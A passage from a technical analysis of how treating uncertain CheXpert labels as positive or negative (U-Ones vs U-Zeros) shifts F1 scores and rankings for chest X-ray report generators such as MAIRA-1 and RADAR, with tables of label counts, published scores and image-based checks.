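The mapping can't have much effect on an observation that is seldom labeled uncertain. A simple measure of how much it could matter is the number of positive and uncertain labels divided by the number of positive labels, which is the factor by which U-Ones multiplies the positive cases. The table lists this ratio for CheXpert (Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (Boston), based on the training-set counts from Irvin and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues, respectively.

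| Observation | Stanford positive | Stanford uncertain | Factor | Boston positive | Boston uncertain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4,576 | 15,658 | 4.4 | 15,769 | 17,789 | 2.1 |
| Consolidation | 12,730 | 23,976 | 2.9 | 10,487 | 3,022 | 1.3 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 9,020 | 10,148 | 2.1 | 7,004 | 9,307 | 2.3 |
| Atelectasis | 29,333 | 29,377 | 2.0 | 45,088 | 9,897 | 1.2 |
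| Pleural Other | 2,441 | 1,771 | 1.7 | 1,961 | 728 | 1.4 |
| Cardiomegaly | 23,002 | 6,597 | 1.3 | 39,094 | 5,924 | 1.2 |
| Edema | 48,905 | 11,571 | 1.2 | 26,455 | 11,781 | 1.4 |
| Lung Lesion | 6,856 | 1,071 | 1.2 | 6,129 | 1,020 | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 17,313 | 2,663 | 1.2 | 9,317 | 868 | 1.1 |
| Pleural Effusion | 75,696 | 9,419 | 1.1 | 53,188 | 5,345 | 1.1 |
| Fracture | 7,270 | 484 | 1.1 | 3,768 | 299 | 1.1 |
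| Lung Opacity | 92,669 | 4,341 | 1.0 | 50,916 | 2,110 | 1.0 |
| Support Devices | 105,831 | 898 | 1.0 | 65,637 | 96 | 1.0 |
| No Finding | 16,627 | 0 | 1.0 | 75,163 | 0 | 1.0 |

F1 scores for Pneumonia and Enlarged Cardiomediastinum are highly sensitive to the mapping at both hospitals, while those for Consolidation and Atelectasis are highly sensitive only at Stanford. Most generated reports are scored on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from the Boston hospital, so the Boston column is usually the better guide, and the Stanford factors may not apply.

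The Boston counts leave out reports on which NegBio and the CheXpert labeler disagreed. The uncertain count for Cardiomegaly may also be a misprint, because Johnson and colleagues give the same number, 5,924, for disagreements. More importantly, most of the rule-based labelers' uncertain labels on the hand-labeled Boston reports were wrong, so a high factor doesn't prove that radiologists were often in doubt.

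The factor can also differ between splits of the same dataset, though it barely does for edema in MIMIC-CXR. Manzo and Ive found that about 40% of the edema labels in the training split were positive and 20% uncertain, which gives a factor of about 1.5. In the test split, about 52% were positive and 22.6% uncertain, which gives about 1.4.

The effect also appears outside these two collections of chest X-ray reports. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) applied CheXpert labels to a sample of radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, a larger collection of hospital records, and found that counting uncertain mentions raised the frequency of nearly every label.

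The table shows how the factors change F1 for a system that never hedges and has a precision and recall of 0.6 under U-Zeros. Its F1 under U-Ones is lowest if the radiologist hedged none of the findings counted as false positives under U-Zeros, and highest if the radiologist hedged as many of them as possible. Both limits are calculated at Stanford's label frequencies, and the table also gives the F1 for asserting the finding in every report.

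| Observation | F1 under U-Zeros | Lowest F1 under U-Ones | Highest F1 under U-Ones | Always asserting, U-Zeros | Always asserting, U-Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural Effusion | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.682 | 0.575 | 0.624 |
| Atelectasis | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.666 | 0.270 | 0.477 |
| Consolidation | 0.600 | 0.309 | 0.515 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| Pneumonia | 0.600 | 0.221 | 0.369 | 0.048 | 0.195 |

For pneumonia, F1 drops sharply under U-Ones even in the best case. The system asserts pneumonia as often as the radiologists do, but U-Ones also counts hedged cases as positive, which adds 3.4 positives for every asserted one. The system can't match most of these without mentioning pneumonia far more often. A system that hedges as often as the radiologists do could avoid this drop, so the mapping matters most when comparing systems that hedge to different degrees.

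### Why macro-F1 moves more readily than micro-F1

Some of the most exposed observations are rare, so they count for much more in macro-F1 than in micro-F1.

In the test set that Hyland and colleagues used for MAIRA-1, the 14 observations had about 5,800 positive reference labels under U-Zeros. Pneumonia and Consolidation together had 228 of them, or 4%, but their F1 scores are two of the 14 averaged in macro-F1, or 14%. Support Devices, Lung Opacity, Cardiomegaly and Pleural Effusion had 64% of the positive labels, and micro-F1 stays steady because U-Ones barely changes how often these four are positive.

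Some researchers choose macro-F1 because it is sensitive to rare findings. *Ran Score* (2026), a metric that uses a language model to extract 21 findings, is a macro-F1 for this reason. With CheXpert-style labels, the same property makes macro-F1 more sensitive to how uncertain findings are mapped.

Micro-F1 is also an average of the observations' F1 scores, with each observation weighted by its number of positive labels in the reference and generated reports combined. Switching to U-Ones changes both the scores and the weights, and these changes can move micro-F1 in opposite directions.

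Suppose a score covers two observations on 1,000 pairs of reports:

- **Pleural Effusion** has 400 positive labels in the reference reports and 400 in the generated ones. They match in 280 pairs, and there are no uncertain labels.
- **Pneumonia** has 25 positive labels in each set under U-Zeros, and 5 of them match. Under U-Ones there are 110 in the reference reports and 90 in the generated ones, and 40 match.

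| | U-Zeros | U-Ones |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for Pleural Effusion | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 for Pneumonia | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Micro-F1 falls even though neither observation's score does, because pneumonia's weight rises from 6% to 20% and its score is still the lower of the two. A similar effect may explain why U-Ones raises macro-F1 over 14 observations by 3.7 points for both MAIRA-1 and the system in *RADAR* (2025) but hardly changes their micro-F1.

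High exposure doesn't guarantee a change in macro-F1. If a system never mentions an observation, it has no true positives under either mapping, so its F1 for that observation stays at zero. RGRG, the system by Tanida and colleagues, gets zero for Fracture because its training dataset contains no sentences about fractures.

### Two formulas for macro-F1

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) points out that "macro-F1" can refer to two calculations. One calculates F1 for each observation and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall over the observations, then calculates F1 from those two averages. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank systems differently.

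*Improving Chest X-Ray Report Generation by Leveraging Warm Starting* (Nicolson et al., 2022) appears to use the second formula. It reports a macro-F1 of 0.307 for its system. The 14 separate F1 scores in the same table average 0.264, but the F1 calculated from the average precision (0.256) and average recall (0.382) is 0.307.

Their example-based F1 of 0.391 also equals the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall. They compare it with R2Gen's published F1 of 0.276. Applying the same formula to R2Gen's precision and recall gives 0.300, so about a fifth of the gap seems to come from the difference in formulas.

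The mapping can widen the difference between the two formulas. System B's precision and recall are both 0.600 under U-Zeros, but 0.750 and 0.500 under U-Ones. Suppose a second observation also has 0.600 for both under U-Zeros, but 0.500 and 0.750 under U-Ones. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.600 under both mappings. The second formula computes F1 from the average precision and recall, which are both 0.625 under U-Ones. An evaluator who used it would report a gain from 0.600 to 0.625, although neither observation's F1 changed.

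### Pairs without any positive label

A reference report whose only finding is a possible pneumonia has no positive label under U-Zeros. The table shows example-based F1 over 14 observations for three hypothetical generated reports.

| Generated report | U-Zeros | U-Ones |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible pneumonia" | Undefined (no positives in either report) | 1 |
| "Pneumonia" | 0 (Pneumonia is a false positive) | 1 |
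| "No acute abnormality" | 0 (No Finding is a false positive) | 0 (No Finding is a false positive, Pneumonia a false negative) |

In the undefined case, the generated report agrees exactly with the radiologist. The *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, returns 0 by default and displays a warning. The perfect match then gets the same score as a report that calls the patient healthy. The user can instead set the value to 1 or leave such pairs out of the average.

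*Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (2019) sets F1 to 1 when there are no positive examples and the classifier predicts none, because it has labeled everything correctly. This is the better choice for report generation too, although it gives a perfect score for agreement on a finding that the mapping has discarded.

RadEval's code keeps the library's default and turns off all warnings, so a user who changes its mapping to U-Zeros could get zeros for these pairs without noticing.

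The effect of this choice is proportional to the share of undefined pairs. If 5% of pairs are undefined, scoring them 1 instead of 0 raises the example-based F1 by five points. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' test, 12 of 970 pairs were undefined, so the difference would be 1.2 points.

With the CheXpert labeler and all 14 observations, the F1 for a pair of reports is never undefined under U-Ones, because every report has either a positive or uncertain abnormality or a positive No Finding. CheXbert predicts No Finding separately, so a report could have no positive labels. If the score covers only the five competition observations, F1 is often undefined under both mappings, because two normal reports have no positives among those five.

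Macro-F1 has the same problem when an observation has no positive labels in the test set. A random sample of 100 reports with Stanford's label frequencies has about an 8% chance of containing no pneumonia positives under U-Zeros, and a negligible chance under U-Ones. If the system doesn't assert pneumonia in any report either, the F1 for pneumonia is undefined, and setting it to 1 instead of 0 raises a 14-observation macro-F1 by 7.1 points.

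### No Finding

No Finding is never uncertain, so its F1 is the same under both mappings. The labeler marks it positive only when no abnormality is positive or uncertain. If a report's only abnormality is a possible pneumonia, U-Ones makes pneumonia positive, which is consistent with No Finding not being positive. U-Zeros makes pneumonia negative but leaves No Finding unchanged, so the report counts as neither abnormal nor normal.

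Under U-Zeros, a generated report can omit the radiologist's uncertain mention of pneumonia without lowering its score on the pneumonia observation. Its score over all 14 observations can still fall if the uncertain pneumonia was the only abnormality in the reference, because the generated report is then positive for No Finding and the reference is not. An evaluator could avoid this by recalculating No Finding after applying U-Zeros, but the resulting score would not be comparable with published ones.

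The number of No Finding cases also depends on how the evaluator obtains the labels. Hyland and colleagues list 151 No Finding cases among 2,461 in their breakdown by observation, but 533 when they divide the same test set into studies with and without findings. This is probably because the 533 come from the dataset's ready-made labels, which are mostly based on the impression, while the 151 come from running CheXbert on the findings section. Hyland and colleagues give no F1 for the 533 studies, presumably because normal studies have too few positive labels for a meaningful score.

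### What merging blank and negative hides

The N class consists mostly of blank labels. Smit and colleagues list negative and blank labels separately for 190,460 Stanford impressions:

| Observation | Negative | Blank | Blank share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 1,018 | 129,792 | 99% |
| Pneumonia | 1,851 | 168,055 | 99% |
| Consolidation | 19,397 | 133,741 | 87% |
| Pleural Effusion | 25,097 | 78,770 | 76% |
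| Pneumothorax | 47,566 | 122,502 | 72% |

When a generated report asserts pneumonia and the reference label is N, the radiologist usually didn't mention pneumonia. Keeping or dropping these blank references can change F1 as much as the mapping does. Suppose 90% of the N references in System A's test are blank, and the same share of its false positives fall on them. Dropping the blank references would reduce NP from 50 to 5 and raise F1 under U-Zeros from 0.600 to 0.676, a slightly larger gain than switching to U-Ones gives.

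An evaluator could also skip the mapping and calculate micro-F1 over the three classes P, U and N. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains. System A would then score 0.770, mainly because the 635 NN pairs, which F1 normally leaves out, would count as correct.

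## How far published scores move when the mapping changes

Two papers score the same generated reports under both mappings, so any difference in F1 comes from the mapping. On MIMIC-CXR, switching from U-Zeros to U-Ones raises three of the four usual F1 averages by 2 to 6 points out of 100. Many of the gaps between published systems are no larger than that, so a table that mixes the two mappings can rank the wrong system first.

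### The same reports scored both ways

Hyland and colleagues scored seven related systems, all trained on MIMIC-CXR. Three started from versions of LLaVA, a model for images and text. The other four built on one another. The first used a general image encoder (the part that turns the X-ray into numbers), the second replaced it with a radiology encoder, the third used a larger adapter between the encoder and the language model, and the fourth, MAIRA-1, added paraphrased training reports.

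*RADAR* provides an eighth example. Its system drafts a report, keeps the findings that a separate classifier confirms, looks for others in reports on similar X-rays, and then writes the final version. Each cell below gives the F1 with U-Zeros, the F1 with U-Ones and the change.

| System | Macro-F1, 14 observations | Micro-F1, 14 observations | Macro-F1, 5 observations | Micro-F1, 5 observations |
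|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.0 | 25.5 → 29.6 (+4.1) | 43.6 → 44.5 (+0.9) | 36.5 → 41.5 (+5.0) | 45.2 → 48.5 (+3.3) |
| LLaVA-Med | 26.9 → 30.6 (+3.7) | 42.7 → 43.7 (+1.0) | 36.3 → 41.4 (+5.1) | 43.9 → 47.1 (+3.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.6 → 34.2 (+4.6) | 49.0 → 49.6 (+0.6) | 41.7 → 46.8 (+5.1) | 50.5 → 54.0 (+3.5) |
| General encoder | 29.4 → 33.0 (+3.6) | 46.4 → 46.8 (+0.4) | 40.7 → 45.6 (+4.9) | 48.1 → 51.5 (+3.4) |
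| Radiology encoder | 33.4 → 37.9 (+4.5) | 52.2 → 52.6 (+0.4) | 43.2 → 49.4 (+6.2) | 53.6 → 56.7 (+3.1) |
| Larger adapter | 36.6 → 40.4 (+3.8) | 54.6 → 54.5 (−0.1) | 46.0 → 51.1 (+5.1) | 55.2 → 58.1 (+2.9) |
| MAIRA-1 | 38.6 → 42.3 (+3.7) | 55.7 → 55.3 (−0.4) | 47.7 → 51.7 (+4.0) | 56.0 → 58.8 (+2.8) |
| RADAR | 46.0 → 49.7 (+3.7) | 62.7 → 62.7 (0.0) | 56.7 → 60.2 (+3.5) | 65.3 → 67.4 (+2.1) |

The macro averages rise most because they give rare, often-hedged findings as much weight as common ones. These increases don't mean that any system wrote better reports. F1 also depends on how common positive labels are, so Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* when they compared image classifiers against different sets of reference labels.

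Hyland and colleagues also drew 500 random resamples of the test set to estimate how much MAIRA-1's scores depend on which studies it includes.

| Average for MAIRA-1 | U-Zeros (95% confidence interval) | U-Ones (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, 14 observations | 38.6 (37.1–40.1) | 42.3 (40.9–43.6) |
| Micro-F1, 14 observations | 55.7 (54.7–56.8) | 55.3 (54.3–56.2) |
| Macro-F1, 5 observations | 47.7 (45.6–49.5) | 51.7 (49.9–53.1) |
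| Micro-F1, 5 observations | 56.0 (54.5–57.5) | 58.8 (57.4–60.0) |

For both macro averages, the confidence intervals under the two mappings don't overlap, so the choice of mapping affects the score more than sampling variation in the test set does. Each interval covers the uncertainty under one mapping only, so it doesn't account for the error introduced by comparing scores that use different mappings.

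### Scores for separate observations

Both papers also report F1 for each observation, but only under U-Zeros. The second column gives the number of positive labels in MAIRA-1's test set.

| Observation | Positive | MAIRA-1 F1 (95% confidence interval) | RADAR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Devices | 1,001 | 84.5 (82.7–86.0) | 84.4 |
| Pleural Effusion | 833 | 68.9 (66.3–71.3) | 74.4 |
| Cardiomegaly | 903 | 64.0 (61.2–66.6) | 71.3 |
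| Lung Opacity | 944 | 49.8 (47.1–52.7) | 56.1 |
| Edema | 436 | 44.0 (39.9–48.6) | 56.0 |
| Atelectasis | 688 | 41.3 (37.8–44.6) | 57.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 55 | 40.8 (29.7–51.2) | 49.6 |
| No Finding | 151 | 38.6 (32.6–44.5) | 39.5 |
| Fracture | 130 | 24.9 (17.3–33.1) | 30.9 |
| Consolidation | 115 | 20.0 (12.9–28.1) | 23.7 |
| Lung Lesion | 146 | 18.8 (11.4–24.9) | 29.1 |
| Pneumonia | 113 | 18.3 (11.7–25.5) | 25.5 |
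| Pleural Other | 77 | 14.7 (6.2–23.5) | 22.8 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 196 | 11.9 (7.4–16.4) | 23.5 |

The averages show roughly where the increase under U-Ones comes from. MAIRA-1's macro-F1 over 14 observations rises by 3.7 points, so its 14 scores rise by about 52 points in total. The five competition observations account for 20 of those points. No Finding can't change, so the other eight observations account for the remaining 32, or about 4 each. The same calculation for RADAR gives 4.3 points each.

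A low F1 rises more easily than a high one, because the break-even point described in the previous section is half the F1 under U-Zeros. For MAIRA-1's F1 to rise, new true positives must exceed only 9% of the uncertain labels for Pneumonia, but 42% for Support Devices. The same rule applies to pooled counts. RADAR's micro-F1 over 14 observations stays at 62.7 when the mapping changes, which implies that its new true positives amount to about 31% of the uncertain labels.

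### Whether systems change places

Changing the mapping does not change the order of the eight systems on any of the four averages (112 pairwise comparisons). For example, RADAR leads MAIRA-1 by 7.4 points on macro-F1 over 14 observations under both mappings.

The mapping can still change the size of a lead. MAIRA-1's lead in macro-F1 over five observations against the version with the radiology encoder and the smaller adapter falls from 4.5 points under U-Zeros to 2.3 under U-Ones. Its lead over the version without paraphrased reports falls from 1.7 points to 0.6.

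This stability is encouraging, but the eight systems are similar. All were trained on reports from the same hospital, seven come from one team, and they probably hedge in similar ways. Systems that hedge very differently could switch ranks, as the hypothetical systems in the previous section did.

One pair of systems does swap ranks on another dataset, CheXpert Plus, which adds the full report texts to CheXpert's images. RADAR's developers also tested their system there, comparing it with its "backbone", the underlying model without the additional findings, and with SwinV2-BERT, an older system whose scores they took from another paper. That version of SwinV2-BERT was trained on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, while RADAR and its backbone were trained only on MIMIC-CXR.

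| System | Macro-F1, 14 observations | Micro-F1, 14 observations | Macro-F1, 5 observations | Micro-F1, 5 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, U-Zeros | 36.2 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 52.4 |
| RADAR, U-Ones | 40.1 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Backbone, U-Zeros | 28.2 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Backbone, U-Ones | 31.7 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| SwinV2-BERT, mapping not given | 36.6 | 56.0 | 49.5 | 53.2 |

On Stanford's reports, the backbone leads RADAR by 2.0 points in macro-F1 over five observations under U-Zeros, but RADAR leads by 3.8 under U-Ones. Switching from U-Zeros to U-Ones raises RADAR's score by 12.3 points, about three times as much as on MIMIC-CXR. A larger shift is plausible because uncertain labels for consolidation and atelectasis are much more common in Stanford's reports than in MIMIC-CXR.

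However, the test set has only 62 studies. If consolidation were positive in four reference reports and four generated ones, one more match would raise its F1 by 25 points and the five-observation average by 5, which is more than either lead. The reversal shows that the mapping can change a ranking, but it doesn't show which system is better.

The comparison with SwinV2-BERT is more troubling because the result depends on how the earlier paper counted uncertain labels. RADAR's developers say that their system surpasses the SwinV2-BERT version trained on both datasets. On label-based scores, it does so for three of the four averages if RADAR uses U-Ones, and for none if it uses U-Zeros.

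### How the shifts compare with published leads

The next table compares the shifts on MIMIC-CXR with how far RADAR and MAIRA-X exceed the best earlier score in their own comparison tables. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) present MAIRA-X in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. MAIRA-2, Libra and M4CXR are earlier report generators.

| Average | Change from U-Zeros to U-Ones, eight systems | RADAR's lead | MAIRA-X's lead |
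|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, 14 observations | +3.6 to +4.6 | 4.4 over MAIRA-2 | 4.5 over MAIRA-2 |
| Micro-F1, 14 observations | −0.4 to +1.0 | 2.1 over M4CXR | 5.6 over MAIRA-2 |
| Macro-F1, 5 observations | +3.5 to +6.2 | 2.9 over Libra | 0.6 over Libra |
| Micro-F1, 5 observations | +2.1 to +3.5 | 3.5 over M4CXR | 2.9 over Libra and MAIRA-2 |

The smallest shift in macro-F1 over five observations is larger than either lead. Shifts and leads are about the same size for macro-F1 over 14 observations and micro-F1 over five. Only micro-F1 over 14 observations is fairly safe from a mix-up of mappings on this dataset.

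These leads may still be correct. RADAR's main comparison uses U-Zeros, and if the earlier papers did too, the mapping does not affect which model scores highest. But when Sharma and colleagues describe their metric, they name CheXbert without giving a mapping, and they took most of the competing scores from earlier papers.

Without knowing which mapping MAIRA-X's score uses, a reader can't tell whether MAIRA-X outperforms RADAR. Its macro-F1 over 14 observations is 47.2, which is higher than RADAR's 46.0 under U-Zeros but lower than RADAR's 49.7 under U-Ones.

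### How a mixed table creates or hides a lead

Hyland and colleagues compare MAIRA-1 with Med-PaLM M, Google's general medical model, without mixing mappings. The last two columns show what would have happened if they had compared MAIRA-1's U-Ones scores with Med-PaLM M's U-Zeros scores.

| Average | Med-PaLM M, U-Zeros | MAIRA-1, U-Zeros | MAIRA-1's lead | MAIRA-1, U-Ones | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
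| Macro-F1, 14 observations | 39.8 | 38.6 | −1.2 | 42.3 | +2.5 |
| Micro-F1, 14 observations | 53.6 | 55.7 | +2.1 | 55.3 | +1.7 |
| Macro-F1, 5 observations | 51.6 | 47.7 | −3.9 | 51.7 | +0.1 |
| Micro-F1, 5 observations | 57.9 | 56.0 | −1.9 | 58.8 | +0.9 |

MAIRA-1 scores higher in one of four comparisons when the mappings match, but the same reports would score higher in all four if the mappings were mixed.

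A table that mixes mappings can also understate a lead. Tanida and colleagues' system, RGRG, has a micro-F1 of 54.7 over five observations under U-Ones. MAIRA-1 scores 58.8 under the same mapping, a lead of 4.1 points. If the table listed MAIRA-1's U-Zeros score of 56.0 instead, the lead would appear to be 1.3 points.

Some published tables mix scores computed under different mappings. RADAR's main table lists MAIRA-1's macro-F1 as 42.3 under U-Ones and 38.6 under U-Zeros, and lists 41.6 for its successor, MAIRA-2. A reader who overlooks the note about mappings could compare 42.3 with 41.6 and conclude that the older system is better.

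A second table in the RADAR paper compares the system's macro-F1 over 14 observations with that of older specialist systems. One of these, ICON, scores 46.4. If that score was computed with U-Zeros, it is 0.4 points higher than RADAR's under the same mapping. If it was computed with U-Ones, it is 3.3 points lower.

### Other reasons why scores may not be comparable

Two scores with the same mapping can still measure different things, partly because they may cover different sections of the report, as Hyland and colleagues noted. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), which presents Flamingo-CXR, gives a similar warning about RadGraph F1, a score based on the findings and relations in a report. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) avoids the problem by giving separate results for the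 findings section alone and for the findings and impression sections together.

Test cases also differ between papers, even when they use the "official" MIMIC-CXR test split. MAIRA-1 uses 2,461 frontal images. Med-PaLM M uses 4,834 images because it counts side views as separate cases, and RGRG uses 32,711 because it follows a different split. The choice of cases can change the scores. MAIRA-1's macro-F1 over 14 observations is 39.1 on studies that come with an indication and 36.9 on those without one. This 2.2-point difference is smaller than the mapping's effect on macro-F1, but for micro-F1 over 14 observations the difference is 1.3 points, which is larger than the mapping's effect of 0.4.

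A different dataset can have a much larger effect. R2Gen's published F1 is 27.6 on MIMIC-CXR, but *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) lists it as 18.1 on CheXpert Plus. The mapping, the labeler and the averaging method may also differ, so the dataset may not explain the whole gap.

Papers also use different labelers. *REVA-PO* (2026) counts uncertain labels as negative, as MAIRA-1's U-Zeros scores do, but uses the CheXpert labeler, which classifies some hedges differently from CheXbert. Kobayashi and colleagues replaced CheXbert with GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model, and found that systems still had trouble with the same types of finding. They checked only which findings systems miss, so F1 could still change with the labeler.

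Sometimes the averaging method matters more than the mapping. In RADAR's table of specialist systems, a system called Controllable leads with 55.3, ahead of RADAR's 49.7 under U-Ones. RADAR's developers suggest that Controllable's treatment of uncertain cases may explain the gap. But 55.3 is also, to within rounding, the harmonic mean of the precision and recall in the same row. An ordinary macro-F1 would rarely match that figure, so there are two likely explanations:

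- Controllable's score is an F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. The same formula gives RADAR 51.1, and Controllable's lead falls from 5.6 points to 4.2.
- Controllable's score is a micro-F1. RADAR's micro-F1 is 62.7, so RADAR is ahead by 7.4 points.

Even copied scores for the same system can differ. Libra's macro-F1 over five observations is 53.8 in RADAR's table but 52.6 in Sharma and colleagues' table. MAIRA-X scores 53.2, which is between the two. MAIRA-2's scores also differ between the tables, by 1.1 points on each macro average. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) also used other teams' published scores for the comparison in *MAIRA-2*, because many of the systems weren't publicly available.

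Because of these differences, subtracting one paper's U-Zeros score from another's U-Ones score doesn't measure the effect of the mapping. Adding 4 points to an old macro-F1 doesn't reliably convert it to the other mapping either, since the shift was 3.5 to 6.2 points for five observations on MIMIC-CXR and 12.3 for RADAR on CheXpert Plus.

### Report generators in late 2026

The systems with scores under both mappings date from 2023 to 2025, and report generators have improved since. UniRG-CXR, the system in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, was trained partly by reinforcement learning, with several report-quality metrics as the reward. In January 2026, it had the best results on ReXrank across four datasets. Such training could also change how often a system describes findings as uncertain, and therefore how far its scores move when the mapping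 changes.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray exams without knowing who or what had written them. They found critical errors in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of the original ones. In an earlier study of Flamingo-CXR, on different data, the rate for generated reports was 18%.

Hospitals have begun to use such systems to draft reports. In a study at one academic health system, drafts cut the average time per X-ray from 189 to 160 seconds, and reviewers of 800 imaging studies found no difference in accuracy (HealthDay, *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency*, 2025).

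The US Food and Drug Administration has given at least two chest X-ray systems its Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up review but does not authorize their sale. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a model from its Cognita laboratory received the designation in March 2026, and radiologists already use the company's models under a research protocol. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that its drafting system, First Read, had received the same designation.

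## Which mapping agrees better with the image and with radiologists

Radiologists' readings of the X-rays can show how often a finding that a report described as uncertain was present. This provides a separate check on the mappings, because a higher F1 under one mapping doesn't show that the mapping is more accurate.

Comparing a mapping with the image and with radiologists tests whether its labels are true, whereas clinical-efficacy F1 measures how closely a generated report matches the reference report. These can conflict. If the radiologist writes "possible atelectasis", the generated report asserts atelectasis, and the X-ray does show it, then the generated report is true but more certain than its reference. The X-ray can't be used to decide whether the two reports should count as a match.

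### How often uncertain findings were present

The most direct evidence comes from CheXpert's test set of 500 studies. A radiologist labeled the impression of each report, and five radiologists labeled each X-ray without seeing the report. The five marked each finding as present, uncertain likely, uncertain unlikely or absent. Irvin and colleagues counted the first two as positive and the other two as negative, then took the majority vote. The image labels therefore also depend on a mapping, which splits uncertain answers by likelihood. Neither U-Ones nor U-Zeros can make that split, because a report's uncertain label doesn't record whether the radiologist thought the finding was likely.

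*VisualCheXbert* compares the two sets of labels. It doesn't list how many uncertain findings the X-rays confirmed, but its published scores are enough to work this out. For atelectasis, 153 X-rays were positive. If every uncertain report label counts as correct, the reports missed 75 of these and had 31 false positives, so the other 78 positive X-rays had reports labeled either positive or uncertain. If every uncertain label counts as wrong, F1 is 0.230 and Cohen's kappa is −0.014. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) Only one combination fits all these figures: 29 of the 78 reports were positive and 49 uncertain, and another 39 reports were uncertain although the X-ray was negative. The worst-case F1 is then

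2 × 29 / (2 × 29 + 75 + 49 + 31 + 39) = 0.230

The same calculation works for four other observations. The table shows how often the X-ray was positive, depending on the label of the report.

| Observation | Report uncertain | Report positive | Report negative or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 49 of 88 (56%) | 29 of 60 (48%) | 75 of 352 (21%) |
| Edema | 11 of 24 (46%) | 41 of 90 (46%) | 26 of 386 (7%) |
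| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 17 of 38 (45%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 223 of 444 (50%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 4 of 10 (40%) | 46 of 61 (75%) | 101 of 429 (24%) |
| Pleural Effusion | 5 of 24 (21%) | 88 of 153 (58%) | 11 of 323 (3%) |

Overall, the X-rays confirmed 86 of 184 uncertain findings (47%). Counting them all as positive would give 98 wrong labels, and counting them all as negative would give 86, so neither mapping has a clear advantage.

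The better mapping depends on the observation, however. Reports of possible atelectasis matched the X-ray at least as often as reports that asserted it, and the same was true of edema. The atelectasis result fits Irvin and colleagues' view that "possible atelectasis" usually names the most likely finding. For pleural effusion, uncertain reports were much less likely to be right than positive ones, so U-Zeros agrees better with the image. In one of *VisualCheXbert*'s examples, a report mentions a "possible small right pleural effusion" but the X-ray is labeled negative. A radiologist who reviewed the case called the effusion borderline.

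For Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, an uncertain label carried no useful information, because the condition was about as common when the report was negative or blank as when it was uncertain. This is partly because radiologists labeling reports were instructed to leave this observation blank if they had already marked the more specific Cardiomegaly as positive, while those labeling images judged each observation separately.

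### Training image classifiers under each mapping

Irvin and colleagues' training experiment tests the mappings less directly. They trained classifiers with each of their five methods and tested them on 200 other studies, which three radiologists had labeled from the images. If most uncertain findings are present, a classifier trained with U-Ones should recognize findings better than one trained with U-Zeros.

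The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| U-Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
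| U-Ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| U-SelfTrained | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

U-Ones was the best method for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues suggest this is because Stanford radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the labeler marks as uncertain for both. The radiologists who read the images often decided that these patients had atelectasis and not consolidation. U-Ones labels both findings as positive, so in those cases it is right about atelectasis but wrong about consolidation.

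The 95% confidence intervals for U-Ones and U-Zeros overlap for both atelectasis (0.806–0.910 with U-Ones, 0.751–0.872 with U-Zeros) and consolidation (0.854–0.944 with U-Ones, 0.898–0.966 with U-Zeros). Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both classifiers were tested on the same X-rays and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. In a test that accounts for this pairing, the atelectasis difference was significant (p = 0.03). For consolidation, even the best and worst of the five methods did not differ significantly.

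The atelectasis result is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Irvin and colleagues picked the best and worst of five methods before comparing them, and they used the same 200 studies to choose which saved versions of each classifier to test. They also describe U-Zeros as the best approach for consolidation, although three other methods scored slightly higher.

For cardiomegaly, treating uncertainty as a separate class (U-MultiClass) helped more than labeling uncertain findings as positive or negative, but the only significant difference was between U-MultiClass and U-Ignore (p < 0.01).

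### Labelers against image labels

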